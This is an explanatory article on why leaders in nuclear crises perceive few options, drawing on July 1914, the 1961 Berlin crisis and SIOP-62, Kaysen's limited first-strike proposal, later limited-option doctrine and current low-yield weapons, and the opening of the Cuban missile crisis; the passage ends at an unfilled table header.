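# Perceived lack of options in nuclear crises, and how AI could change the time to decide

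## How leaders come to believe they have only extreme options

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and leaders think that war may be near. Leaders choose among the options they believe they have, which may be fewer than the options that exist. At worst, a head of government sees only extreme options: a nuclear first strike (a large attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them), all-out retaliation, or capitulation.

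Leaders have perceived a lack of options in nuclear crises from Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 to the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. Artificial intelligence that analyzes warning data, drafts plans or advises leaders could change how long they have to decide and how many options they see. Much of the theory, though, comes from Cold War political scientists and psychologists who drew heavily on the crisis of July 1914, before nuclear weapons existed. Several governments had published large collections of their internal papers from that crisis.

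### Crises and perceived options

Perhaps the best-known definition of a crisis comes from the American political scientist Charles Hermann. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, he wrote that a crisis threatens a government's high-priority goals, leaves it little time to respond before the situation changes, and takes its leaders by surprise. He expected leaders to overreact or underreact more often when all three traits are present than when only one or two are, because they have little information and fall back on rough historical analogies and their existing views of the enemy.

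"Little time" can mean several days. President Truman held his first meeting on the invasion of South Korea on 25 June 1950 and committed ground troops on 30 June. In October 1962, President Kennedy proclaimed a blockade of Cuba a week after the first meeting on the Soviet missiles there. Hermann placed both decisions near the short end of his scale, and noted that a ballistic missile attack already in flight would leave even less time.

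Hermann's definition of a crisis is narrower than ordinary usage. For example, he did not count the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in 1958 as a crisis for Washington. He called a situation "reflexive" when the threat is high and time is short but leaders have long expected the event. Leaders in a reflexive situation probably have a contingency plan, and because they have thought about the problem before, they may carry out the plan almost automatically, faster than they would decide in a true crisis. His example is the Berlin blockade of 1948. General Clay, the American commander, had proposed an airlift by early April, and when Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day. That plan happened to be mild. A warning of nuclear attack would share features of both a crisis and a reflexive situation, since governments have planned for such an attack for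 decades but would not expect it on the day.

Hermann also held that leaders act on the situation as they interpret it, which may differ from the actual situation. Likewise, they choose among the options they perceive. An option is available if the government could carry it out with the forces, time and authority it has, and perceived if the leader believes it could. A leader may not know of an available option, or may wrongly think it impossible. A leader may also count on a move that the country's forces cannot make.

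Both errors differ from a third situation, in which a leader sees an option, finds it intolerable, and says that he had no choice. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) gives the example of Japan in 1941, which could have avoided war with the United States by giving up its domination of China. Its leaders regarded that as equivalent to sacrificing national survival. They overestimated their chance of winning, but Jervis argues that they might have attacked even without that mistake. More information about their options would not necessarily have changed their minds.

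### Four ways the list of options shrinks

The simplest cause is a war plan with no smaller option. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965), a study of top-level communications before the First World War, gives two examples. Russia's generals resisted an attempt to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. Germany's Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, and Moltke, his chief of staff, replied that nobody could improvise the movement of an army of a million men. Similarly, a limited nuclear option, a strike much smaller than the full war plan, is of little use to a president if nobody has prepared it.

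Having several prepared plans does not entirely solve this. George (1986) warned in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that officials under pressure may apply a plan unchanged to a situation that differs in important ways from the one it was written for. They are more likely to do this when they have less time. Secrecy makes the problem worse because fewer people outside the planning unit can examine a plan before it reaches the leader.

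Leaders may also see only extreme options when they fear that their own forces would not survive an attack. Strategists speak of crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack. Stability is low if a surprise attack would destroy missiles, bombers or command posts, because a leader may then think the only choice is to use the forces or lose them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how this fear can grow as each side considers what the other fears. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot, and so on.

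Leaders act on what they believe weapons can do. Holsti points out that in 1914 no state could deliver a sudden blow that crippled an enemy's ability to retaliate. Yet in the last week before general war, leaders increasingly believed that their potential enemies had both the ability and the intention to do so. He concluded that keeping the peace takes more than forces that can safely wait. Leaders must also think that waiting is better than acting, and believe that the enemy's leaders think so too. Jervis is more cautious about how much this explains. He thinks the belief in a first-strike advantage made war hard to avoid once the crisis was severe, but may have been neither necessary nor sufficient for war. German leaders also feared that they would soon be unable to win quickly, and that fear could have led them to start a preventive war even if nobody had expected an imminent attack.

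Stress can directly impair a leader's judgment. George defines stress as the anxiety or fear that people feel when they see a severe threat to something they value. A moderate amount tends to improve performance, but too much harms it, and the point at which it becomes harmful differs between people and between tasks. According to George's summary of the research, people under acute stress consider fewer alternatives, and not necessarily the best ones. They return to solutions that worked before, improvise less, and stop looking for information too early. They may also engage in what psychologists call "bolstering", in which a person facing a hard choice convinces himself that one option is better than it is and the others are worse.

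How far this applies to heads of government is less certain. George noted that most experimental subjects were students, many tested alone, whereas leaders have experience and staffs. Detailed studies of real crises often found that the quality of decisions held steady or improved. But a high official of the Kennedy administration told George in 1984 that two important members of the president's advisory group had become passive during the missile crisis and could not do their work. Colleagues noticed and took over their duties, but it would be much harder to notice that a leader had merely stopped thinking of alternatives.

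Fear of loss compounds the effect of stress. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give more weight to losses. Many people who must choose between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing take the gamble, although the average loss is the same. A leader may face a similar choice between a certain loss, such as a concession to the enemy, and a war that might possibly succeed. If he compares both outcomes with the position he held last month, he may stop considering the concession, although he knows it exists. Jervis argues that states are much more likely to go to war because they are pessimistic about what will happen if they don't fight than because they hope to gain. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army thought it had an even chance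 of winning, and its navy expected to lose half its forces.

The last of the four is a deadline. Time compression, meaning less time between a warning or an enemy move and the moment a decision is due, rules out options that need time to prepare, such as consulting allies or moving troops. It also leaves less time to think of new ones. The deadline may be physical, like the flight time of a missile, or the enemy may set it. In 1962 American officials inferred one themselves, reasoning that once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were operational, removing them would risk a launch.

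According to George, people often respond to a shock with denial or by blaming someone else, then recover and deal with the problem sensibly, but only if they have enough time. Organizations tend to search more widely for information under stress, unless time is too short. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an article on biases in nuclear decisions, adds that time pressure makes people rely more on feeling and less on analysis. According to the article, the danger is likely to be greatest under personalist rulers, who need to convince few others and who pick advisers for loyalty. Such advisers are unlikely to bring up an alternative that the ruler has already dismissed.

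These causes reinforce each other. Under a policy of launch on warning, for instance, a government fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The fear of losing the missiles creates a deadline, which leaves time only for plans that already exist.

### Giving up options on purpose

Leaders sometimes discard options deliberately. Schelling called this commitment, and in a passage that Holsti quotes, he explained that its purpose is to leave the "last clear chance to decide the outcome with the other party". If two drivers are heading toward each other on a narrow road and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can prevent the crash. A government can attempt something similar by stationing troops where they cannot retreat, or by making a public promise that would be ruinous to break.

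Deliberate commitment and an unintended loss of options look alike to outsiders, because in both cases the leader announces that he has no choice. A leader who commits himself knows what he has given up, wants the enemy to know it too, and needs the enemy to have some way out. When rigid plans or stress have reduced a leader's options, he may not know that some of them ever existed.

Commitment can still end in war. Jervis considers a contest in which both sides would prefer any outcome, even surrender, to fighting. War should not happen there as long as each side controls its own actions, because either can back down at the last moment. But a government may lose that control if it binds itself in the mistaken belief that the other side will retreat, or if it has given local commanders authority in advance to fire nuclear weapons. The tactic also depends on the enemy believing that he still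 has a choice. Holsti's work on 1914 tests whether leaders under stress do believe that.

### What leaders wrote in July 1914

Holsti studied, among other things, how leaders in a severe crisis see their own alternatives compared with those of their allies and enemies. He used content analysis, in which coders classify the statements in documents by fixed rules so that a researcher can count them. The documents were the diplomatic papers of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia from the assassination of the Austrian archduke at the end of June to the outbreak of general war in early August. The reliability between coders, which measures how consistently different people classify the same text, was 0.87 out of a possible 1.

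For several of his tests, Holsti divided the weeks into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation, so the early periods are long and the last ones short. To test whether time pressure grew, he ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as an important factor, adjusted for the amount of documentation, and compared the ranks for 27 June to 28 July with those for 29 July to 4 August. His statistic, U, counts how often a score from one group precedes a score from the other in the ranking. A low U means the two groups hardly overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

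Holsti's overall finding, which George quotes from a 1972 book, was that time pressure grew more prominent as stress increased and that leaders concentrated on immediate consequences. They saw their own and their allies' alternatives as limited and shrinking, but believed the enemy was relatively free to choose. As a result, Holsti thought, they felt less and less responsible for what they were doing.

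The letters and notes of the last days illustrate the pattern, with Berlin and London each thinking that the other was free to make the decisive move. When the Kaiser read that the Tsar had taken military measures, he concluded that he must mobilize too, and told the Tsar that it was still in the Tsar's power to avert disaster. He also thought that a serious word from London to St Petersburg and Paris would calm the situation at once. Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote that mediation could begin by any method Germany liked, if only Germany would "press the button". He described France as obliged to fight because of its alliance.

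Leaders may have reported fewer choices as that week went on because their options really were disappearing as one army after another mobilized. Twelve periods from a single crisis are too few to settle this. But disappearing options are a much weaker explanation for why leaders saw more choices for their enemies than for themselves, because if each of two opponents believes that he is cornered and the other is free, at least one of them is wrong.

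Holsti then compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without war, examining time pressure, policy options and communication in both. American officials also felt short of time in 1962, and George's informant leaves little doubt that they were under strain. Yet Kennedy kept asking his advisers for other options when the choice seemed about to narrow, which shows that stress does not always reduce leaders to a single option.

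The comparison cannot show that the narrowing of perceived options in 1914 caused the war. It rests on two crises half a century apart, which involved different weapons and different numbers of governments and were chosen because of their known outcomes. Holsti wrote that a social scientist might reject the hypothesis if the 1914 pattern appeared in only one crisis in ten, but that with modern weapons, one in ten would be no comfort.

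### Real belief or later excuse

The main objection to this is that a government that chose war would also say "we had no choice". Holsti accepted that leaders may have political reasons for such statements, especially in papers meant for the public. He therefore looked separately at the most private material, which officials wrote only for their own small circle, including the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams and the internal minutes of Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. On the points at issue, these documents did not differ from the rest in any important way.

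That deals well with propaganda but less well with self-deception, because people also justify themselves in private. Jervis notes that a leader may begin with no clear perception and form one later to fit what he has already done. A marginal note from 30 July could be sincere and still rationalize a step its writer took on 28 July. Holsti himself cites a contrary 1941 study by the sociologist Theodore Abel, who maintained that governments decide on war by careful calculation, long before the fighting. If that holds for 1914, the talk of necessity came after the real decision.

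The archives pose a further difficulty. Levy and Vasquez recount in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that governments published volumes of documents from their own archives, and the debate over who was to blame became highly political. The German military historian Bernhard Schwertfeger spoke of a "world war of documents". Levy and Vasquez also mention a problem of method that arises when scholars test a theory on a famous case that helped to shape it. The problem is relevant here because 1914 has influenced ideas about crisis decisions a good deal.

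Better evidence of what leaders really believed would come from records they made before the decision and did not expect outsiders to read. Even in those records, leaders' requests are better evidence than their assertions. If a leader asked for a smaller option and learned that none existed, he wanted one and did not invent the lack of it later as an excuse. A leader who rejected a smaller option and gave reasons knew about it but judged it worse. If the record doesn't mention anyone requesting or offering a smaller option, it may never have occurred to anyone, though the lack of a mention is weak evidence.

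By this standard, the evidence from 1914 is mixed. Russia's attempt at partial mobilization and the Kaiser's wish to turn east both conflicted with rigid plans, which supports the view that the limits were real to the men concerned. But the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, urged Vienna on 30 July to accept mediation, so he could still see a course short of general war. Moltke, also in Berlin, was working against that course by telling Vienna to stand firm and mobilize at once.

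### An example with assumed numbers

A small calculation shows how much one extra option can matter. Suppose a leader fears a nuclear attack and puts its probability at *p*. If he strikes first, his country will suffer 60 arbitrary units of harm, because the enemy will retaliate with its surviving weapons. If he waits, his country will suffer 100 units if the attack comes and none if it does not, so the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*. If he sees only these two options and wants to minimize expected harm, he should strike whenever *p* is above 0.60.

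Now an adviser points out that the leader could disperse his forces by moving aircraft and mobile missiles away from their known bases. Dispersing brings a loss of 5 whether or not an attack comes, but it reduces the loss from an attack from 100 to 65. The expected loss is 5 + 65*p*. Striking has a lower expected loss than dispersing only if 5 + 65*p* is greater than 60, which requires *p* to be above 55/65, or about 0.85.

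| Believed chance of attack | Strike first | Wait | Disperse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 90 | 63.5 |

A leader who believes *p* is 0.7 strikes first if they see only two options, but disperses if they see the third, even with the same information about the enemy, the same values and the same arithmetic. For any *p* between 0.60 and about 0.85, the leader strikes first only because they don't see the option to disperse. Above that range, dispersal no longer helps, and only a better estimate of *p* or a different kind of option would.

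The example assumes that the harm from a first strike is known, though nobody could know it, and that any number of deaths can be traded for a lower risk. It leaves out loss aversion, negotiation, and the value of the information that a few more hours might bring. Dispersal, the third column, also takes time and might not be an option once missiles are in flight.

The most serious omission is the effect of the leader's own actions on *p*. An enemy who sees bombers leaving their bases may think they are preparing to attack, and so become more likely to strike. With the numbers above, starting from *p* = 0.7, dispersal remains the best choice only if it raises *p* to no more than about 0.85. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 1914, when the Tsar, approving a list of forces to mobilize, added the Baltic fleet in his own hand. None of his ministers remarked that Germany would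 see this as a hostile act. The Russian fleet was no match for the German one, but the Kaiser felt threatened by Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic. He overrode his chancellor's plea to leave the German fleet in Norway and ordered it home to Kiel.

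## The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the all-out war plan

In 1961 the United States had one plan for nuclear war with the Soviet Union, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. President Kennedy had reason to fear that a dispute over Berlin would lead to its use. Declassified papers from that September record much of what his staff and commanders told him about the plan, so historians can compare his actual options with those he believed he had.

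### What SIOP-62 let a president choose

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, arranged for Kennedy to be briefed on the plan on 13 September. According to the briefing text, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies and kept 3,729. Many of these were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. Roughly 800 of the aim points were military, and most of the others were cities and industry. President Eisenhower had approved this "optimum mix" in February 1960, after a study found shortcomings in attacking only military targets or only cities. The full force of 2,244 bombers, missiles and other delivery systems would carry 3,267 nuclear weapons.

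The 14 "options" in SIOP-62 were timetables for how much of the force could be launched after a given number of hours of preparation. They ranged from Option 1, under which the 1,004 delivery systems already on alert would launch immediately, to Option 14, under which the whole force would launch after at least 14 hours. All the options used the same target list, but with more preparation time, more of the targets would be hit, with more weapons.

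A president did have a few choices. He could order the attack in retaliation or pre-emptively. He could spare Eastern Europe, apart from its air defenses. Since commanders kept control of their bombers in flight, he could in principle order the commanders to leave out a category of targets, such as cities.

The Chiefs warned Kennedy that leaving anything out carried "grave risks". They had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", with later bombers relying on earlier ones to destroy the defenses in their path. Nobody could rework it quickly once the order had gone out, and weapons held back might not survive. Moltke had given the Kaiser much the same answer in 1914. Kennedy could order a smaller attack, but nobody had prepared one, and his military advisers told him that it might put national survival at risk.

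### Why Berlin made the plan urgent

West Berlin was an enclave deep inside East Germany. After Kennedy met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, the Soviets demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city" (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). In August the Berlin Wall went up, and Western governments wondered what would come next.

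NATO had too few conventional forces to hold West Berlin, or to be confident of fighting through to it. If the Soviets blocked the access routes, American contingency plans called for a series of ground operations, each larger than the last, to reopen them. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, pointed out the weakness of these plans in a memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). If the Soviets answered every step with a stronger force, he wrote, Washington would eventually have to move "from local to general action", which meant SIOP-62, the all-out war plan. He asked whether that was really an appropriate next step after the Soviets had repulsed three divisions at the East German border.

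On 20 July, Kennedy had already heard a briefing on a modeled Soviet surprise attack on the United States. In the model, set in 1963, the attack killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that publishes declassified records.

### Kaysen's smaller first strike

Kaysen wanted the military to prepare an alternative for Berlin. It would still be a first strike, but it would target only the weapons that could reach the United States and kill as few Soviet civilians as possible.

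He counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases they would use on the way to America, and 16 at intercontinental missile sites. The staging bases could be hit an hour later, which left 62 aim points for the first wave. This would take 41 bombers, with 21 hitting two neighboring targets each and 20 hitting one each. Allowing for the loss of a quarter on the way, about 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace. They would fly low to avoid detection and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. The United States would keep a large force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones and accepted its terms.

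The table uses Kaysen's figures, which differ slightly from those in the Chiefs' briefing.

| | SIOP-62, alert force | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 874 | 2,258 | 41 over their targets |
| Aim points | 480 | 1,077 | 62 |
| Expected Soviet deaths | 37% of the population | 54% of the population | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |

All the casualty figures are uncertain. Those for SIOP-62 covered only the first 72 hours, so they left out many later deaths from fallout. They could also be too high, because they were calculated as if at least one weapon would reach every aim point. The planners themselves put the average chance of that at 87%, without allowing for American bases destroyed before launch. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives totals of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese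 and 2.3 million Polish deaths. China would have been attacked whether or not it had joined the war.

Kaysen's own estimate covered only the first wave, and follow-on raids would have killed more people. He assumed that the bombs would explode in the air, which limits fallout, and that the bombing would involve no gross errors. He called his figure for losses on the way "quite arbitrary", and admitted that some Soviet forces might escape however skillfully the crews flew. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many people lived in New York and Chicago.

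An intelligence estimate of 21 September, reprinted in part in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, made the raid look more feasible because it put the Soviet intercontinental force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented and thought there were about 50. But the same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Kaysen proposed to attack those missiles immediately after the first wave, or to deter their use by threatening Soviet cities, but the allies would bear much of the risk in either case.

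Kaysen's memorandum also considered what would happen if the alert bombers took off on a false alarm. They would fly for about six hours to the line where they would turn back unless ordered onward, and after landing they would need another eight hours to be ready again. Kaysen feared that officials, knowing how exposed the country would be in the meantime, would be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false. A precaution meant to keep a president's options open could therefore make the most important option, calling off the attack, look too dangerous.

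### Kennedy's questions and the end of the crisis

General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative, summarized Kaysen's memorandum for Kennedy on 19 September. The same day he forwarded a list of questions for General Thomas Power, who ran both the Strategic Air Command and the staff that had written SIOP-62. Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* contains the list. It includes whether the president could exclude whole areas from attack and, if not, how soon planners could make that possible. It also includes whether commanders could call off the other weapons assigned to a target if the first destroyed it, and what would happen after a false alarm. In one question, written in Kennedy's voice, the president worries about "my ability to control our military effort once a war begins" and asks whether he could stop the attack if the enemy capitulated.

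Taylor suggested the questions and Kennedy agreed to send them, so the wording may not be Kennedy's. Burr still thinks they clearly reflect Kennedy's concerns.

The brief record of the meeting with Power the next day contains few answers. Power thought the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year. He said that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. He also suspected that the Soviets had many more missiles than anyone had found, but Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed this. Kennedy asked how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles. A week later Lemnitzer reported that it would take 5 to 10 minutes if the missiles were fueled and the crews alert, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby. A raid spread over 15 minutes might therefore have given missiles on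 full alert time to launch.

On 11 October Lemnitzer sent Taylor his reply to the criticisms. He accepted that flexibility was desirable, but argued that it was hard to achieve while commanders might have to use their forces or lose them. He said the next plan, SIOP-63, would be better, and he did not object in principle to striking first. Burr concludes that this tacit rejection left Kennedy with no military alternative to SIOP-62, though he adds that it is unclear whether Taylor ever told Kennedy about the reply. Burr's conclusion is a little too strong, since Kennedy could still have ordered commanders to withhold some strikes, but it is probably close to how the matter looked from the White House.

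The record is better evidence of limited options than most of the papers from July 1914, because it contains a request for a smaller option, made before any decision. But it doesn't show that Kennedy felt cornered. He was writing privately to Khrushchev to seek a settlement, and according to Burr he was more interested in avoiding nuclear war than in finding a better way to start one. According to the summary in Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986), Kaysen said that he and his colleague Henry Rowen had never urged that the plan be put in place.

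Khrushchev dropped his deadline in a speech on 17 October. Burr suggests that he realized the West would not comply and was uneasy about the danger of war. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American retaliatory power was so great that provoking it would be "an act of self-destruction". Gilpatric's speech came too late to explain why Khrushchev dropped the deadline, though it may have discouraged him from setting another. Since no ground fighting took place, we don't know what Kennedy would have done after losing a battle for the access roads.

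### From flexible response to NSDM-242

The Kennedy administration's broader answer was flexible response, a policy of preparing to fight at several levels so that a president would not have to choose between doing nothing and fighting a general war. It began with conventional forces. In July 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked for a larger army so that the government could decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a local war. NATO adopted flexible response in 1967.

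The nuclear war plan changed much less. The Chiefs agreed in August 1961 that SIOP-63 should allow a president to withhold attacks on China, Eastern Europe or government control centers. The plan took effect in August 1962, but Burr notes that its options still involved massive use of nuclear weapons. More than a decade later, an interagency study for President Nixon, the *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, found that the SIOP gave the president five attack options, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads.

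In his February 1970 foreign policy report to Congress, Nixon asked whether a president facing a nuclear attack should have no choice except to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians, knowing that the slaughter of Americans would follow. The History News Network quotes Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, as worrying about "our being paralyzed in a crisis" for lack of smaller plans. The interagency study found that the military could generate limited strikes and that theater commanders had some plans of their own. But planners had no national policy on what such strikes were supposed to achieve.

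Nixon's National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), issued on 17 January 1974, was meant to fill that gap. The Pentagon's guidance for carrying it out, *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes major, selected, limited and regional options, and has planners identify targets that they must not attack or that a president could choose to withhold from attack. That December, the Strategic Air Command briefed the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, on a limited strike against Soviet oil and fuel supplies. The Defense Department's notes of the meeting, *Limited Nuclear Option (LNO) Discussion* (1974), include his comments about keeping unnecessary casualties down so that the Soviets would have less incentive to escalate in retaliation.

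The United States was slow to put the directive into practice. A White House review under President Carter, which the National Security Archive has published, found that American forces could execute a list of approved limited options, but judged that the country lacked some of the defensive capabilities that would make the doctrine practical.

### Would a smaller option prevent a nuclear war or start one?

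Schlesinger argued for limited options in his annual report to Congress. The Soviet Union now had a large missile force, so a president who answered a limited attack with an all-out one would invite the destruction of American cities. A president needed options "other than suicide or surrender" (Schlesinger 1974, *Strategic Forces*). Supporters also think limited options make a small nuclear attack less likely, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to respond in kind than a threat of national suicide.

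Critics replied that a president who would never order an all-out attack might well order a small one, and that nobody could guarantee it would stay small. Parts of Nixon's national security bureaucracy also doubted that a nuclear war could be kept small.

The two sides disagree about what a president would do without the option of a smaller attack. Kaysen had touched on this in his memorandum, where he wrote that the choice "may not be between 'go' and 'no-go'"; it might be between his raid and SIOP-62. A smaller attack is better if the president is going to use nuclear weapons anyway, but if he would otherwise have held back, having that option may turn a defeat or a compromise into a nuclear war.

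Suppose a leader puts the harm from conceding at 30 units, from general war at 100, and from a limited strike that stays limited at 10. If *q* is the chance that the limited strike leads to general war, its expected harm is 10 + 90*q*. This leader would concede if he had no limited option, but with one he strikes whenever he believes *q* is below about 0.22. If he thinks it is 0.1, he expects 19 units of harm. If it is really 0.5, he should expect 55, which is much worse than conceding. A leader who puts the harm from conceding at 120 would have chosen general war, so the limited option improves his prospects at any *q* below 1. In the earlier example with dispersal, the third option led a leader to avoid nuclear use. A limited nuclear option can similarly lead a leader to avoid general war, but it can also lead one who would have conceded to use nuclear weapons. This calculation leaves out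 deterrence, which supporters regard as the main benefit.

The value of a limited strike depends largely on whether the enemy would recognize the limit. In 1961 the Chiefs told Kennedy that the Soviets might not be able to distinguish an attack on military targets from a total one, even if Washington announced the difference, because so many of the targets were near cities and fallout would spread so widely. That objection is weaker for a strike with a handful of weapons than for one on 800 aim points. Kaysen relied on keeping the strike small and on sending messages to Khrushchev, but he conceded that it was "a matter of speculation" whether Soviet leaders would have strong enough reasons, and enough time, to respond with restraint. If their strike plans were as automatic as the American one, they too might have had little choice in how to respond.

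No two nuclear powers have ever exchanged limited nuclear strikes, so there is no data for estimating *q*. Berlin slightly supports the critics, because Kennedy lacked a good small option and looked for a settlement. But he never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a different president might have taken General Power's advice.

### Low-yield weapons in 2026

The same argument resumed in 2018, when the first Trump administration proposed two new sea-based weapons. One, the W76-2, is a low-yield warhead for the Trident missiles that American submarines already carry. In a passage that Law in Action quotes, the administration said it wanted to correct any mistaken belief, chiefly in Russia, that there was an "exploitable 'gap'" in American regional deterrence. The Navy sent the warhead to sea at the end of 2019 aboard the USS *Tennessee*. The analyst Hans Kristensen estimated that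 "one or two" of the submarine's missiles carried it. The Pentagon confirmed the deployment a few weeks later, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Confirms Navy Has Deployed Low-Yield SLBM* reports. The warhead still appears to be in service. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, an online listing, includes it among the submarines' warheads in 2026 and gives its yield as about 8 kilotons, roughly half that of the Hiroshima bomb.

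John Rood, then the Pentagon's top policy official, told the Associated Press that the W76-2, a small warhead for the Trident missile, lowered the risk of nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, considers it dangerous because a Trident with a small warhead looks exactly like one with a large warhead. An enemy who detected the launch would have to decide how to respond before finding out which it was.

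The other weapon is a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, the SLCM-N. President Biden's administration tried to cancel it in 2022, but Congress continued the program and then made it mandatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). In April 2026 Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who directs the program, told Congress in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026) that the missile was intended to "expand the President's options" for responding to limited nuclear use and to "strategic non-nuclear attacks". A nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack would be first use by the United States.

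The cruise missile is still in development. The administration requested no money for it in fiscal 2027, and the Navy is spending what remains from a 2025 budget bill. The head of the agency that builds the warhead says his part is ahead of schedule and expects to request more money in fiscal 2028 (ExchangeMonitor, *Williams*, 2026). Congress wants the missile in the field by 2032, but Senator Deb Fischer warned at a May 2026 hearing that the missing funds could jeopardize that date (ExchangeMonitor, *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process*, 2026). A year earlier, Navy officials expected it in 2034 (Shepherd, *Officials*, 2025).

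Until then, a president who wants a small nuclear strike has the W76-2 and weapons carried by aircraft. The aircraft weapons include about 100 tactical bombs at bases in Europe, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Critics of the new weapons think these options are enough. Wolfe replies that the cruise missile would not need the consent of an allied host country.

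## The Cuban missile crisis in Washington and Moscow

On 14 October 1962, a year after the Berlin crisis, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of the 16th. He kept the discovery secret for six days while he and his advisers argued over what to do, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

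According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship (Morgan, 2023), the Soviets planned to install 36 medium-range missiles with a range of about 1,100 miles and 24 with more than twice that range. The longer-range missiles were still at sea when the blockade began, and Khrushchev called them back. The United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border.

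Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians know who proposed what and when. They call his advisers ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, though the group first met under that name on 23 October (Zelikow and May). For Moscow, historians rely on memoirs, participants' later accounts and partly opened archives.

### The first day

The first meeting, shortly before noon on 16 October, was mostly about how large an air strike to launch. Secretary of State Rusk outlined two courses, according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*. The United States could strike quickly, or it could alert allies, warn Khrushchev, approach the Cuban leader Fidel Castro and build up pressure until the other side gave in. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara insisted that any strike come before the missiles were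 operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them before they were fired. He also wanted to hit airfields, aircraft and possible warhead stores, and expected two or three thousand Cuban casualties.

Kennedy seemed to have decided on at least a strike on the missile sites. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, but he left open whether to add a general air strike or an invasion. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, then asked whether Kennedy had definitely decided against a political track, and said that somebody should work one out anyway. Another adviser, probably General Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that they would develop both.

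By the evening meeting, the list of options was longer. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, McNamara described a course between diplomacy and attack. The United States would watch Cuba openly, stop further offensive weapons from arriving by sea, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. The recorder kept running after Kennedy left the room, and McNamara explained the idea in more detail. He admitted that it did not look very acceptable, but added, "But wait until you work on the others."

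The blockade was therefore proposed together with an extreme threat. McNamara wanted to tell Khrushchev that any sign of a launch from Cuba would bring a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and Kennedy made a similar threat about any missile launched from Cuba in his speech of 22 October. The all-out war plan that had troubled Kennedy over Berlin still backed his most moderate military option.

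Kennedy could also have done nothing. McNamara thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, and Kennedy partly agreed, since the Soviets could already destroy the United States. But on 4 and 13 September, when he thought it most unlikely that Khrushchev would send offensive weapons to Cuba, Kennedy had warned publicly that he would not tolerate them there. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told the group. He saw that he could accept the missiles but ruled it out, partly because he thought that backing down from his warnings would invite further challenges.

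The main courses, with arguments from the tapes of 16 and 19 October, were these:

| Course | Who spoke for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
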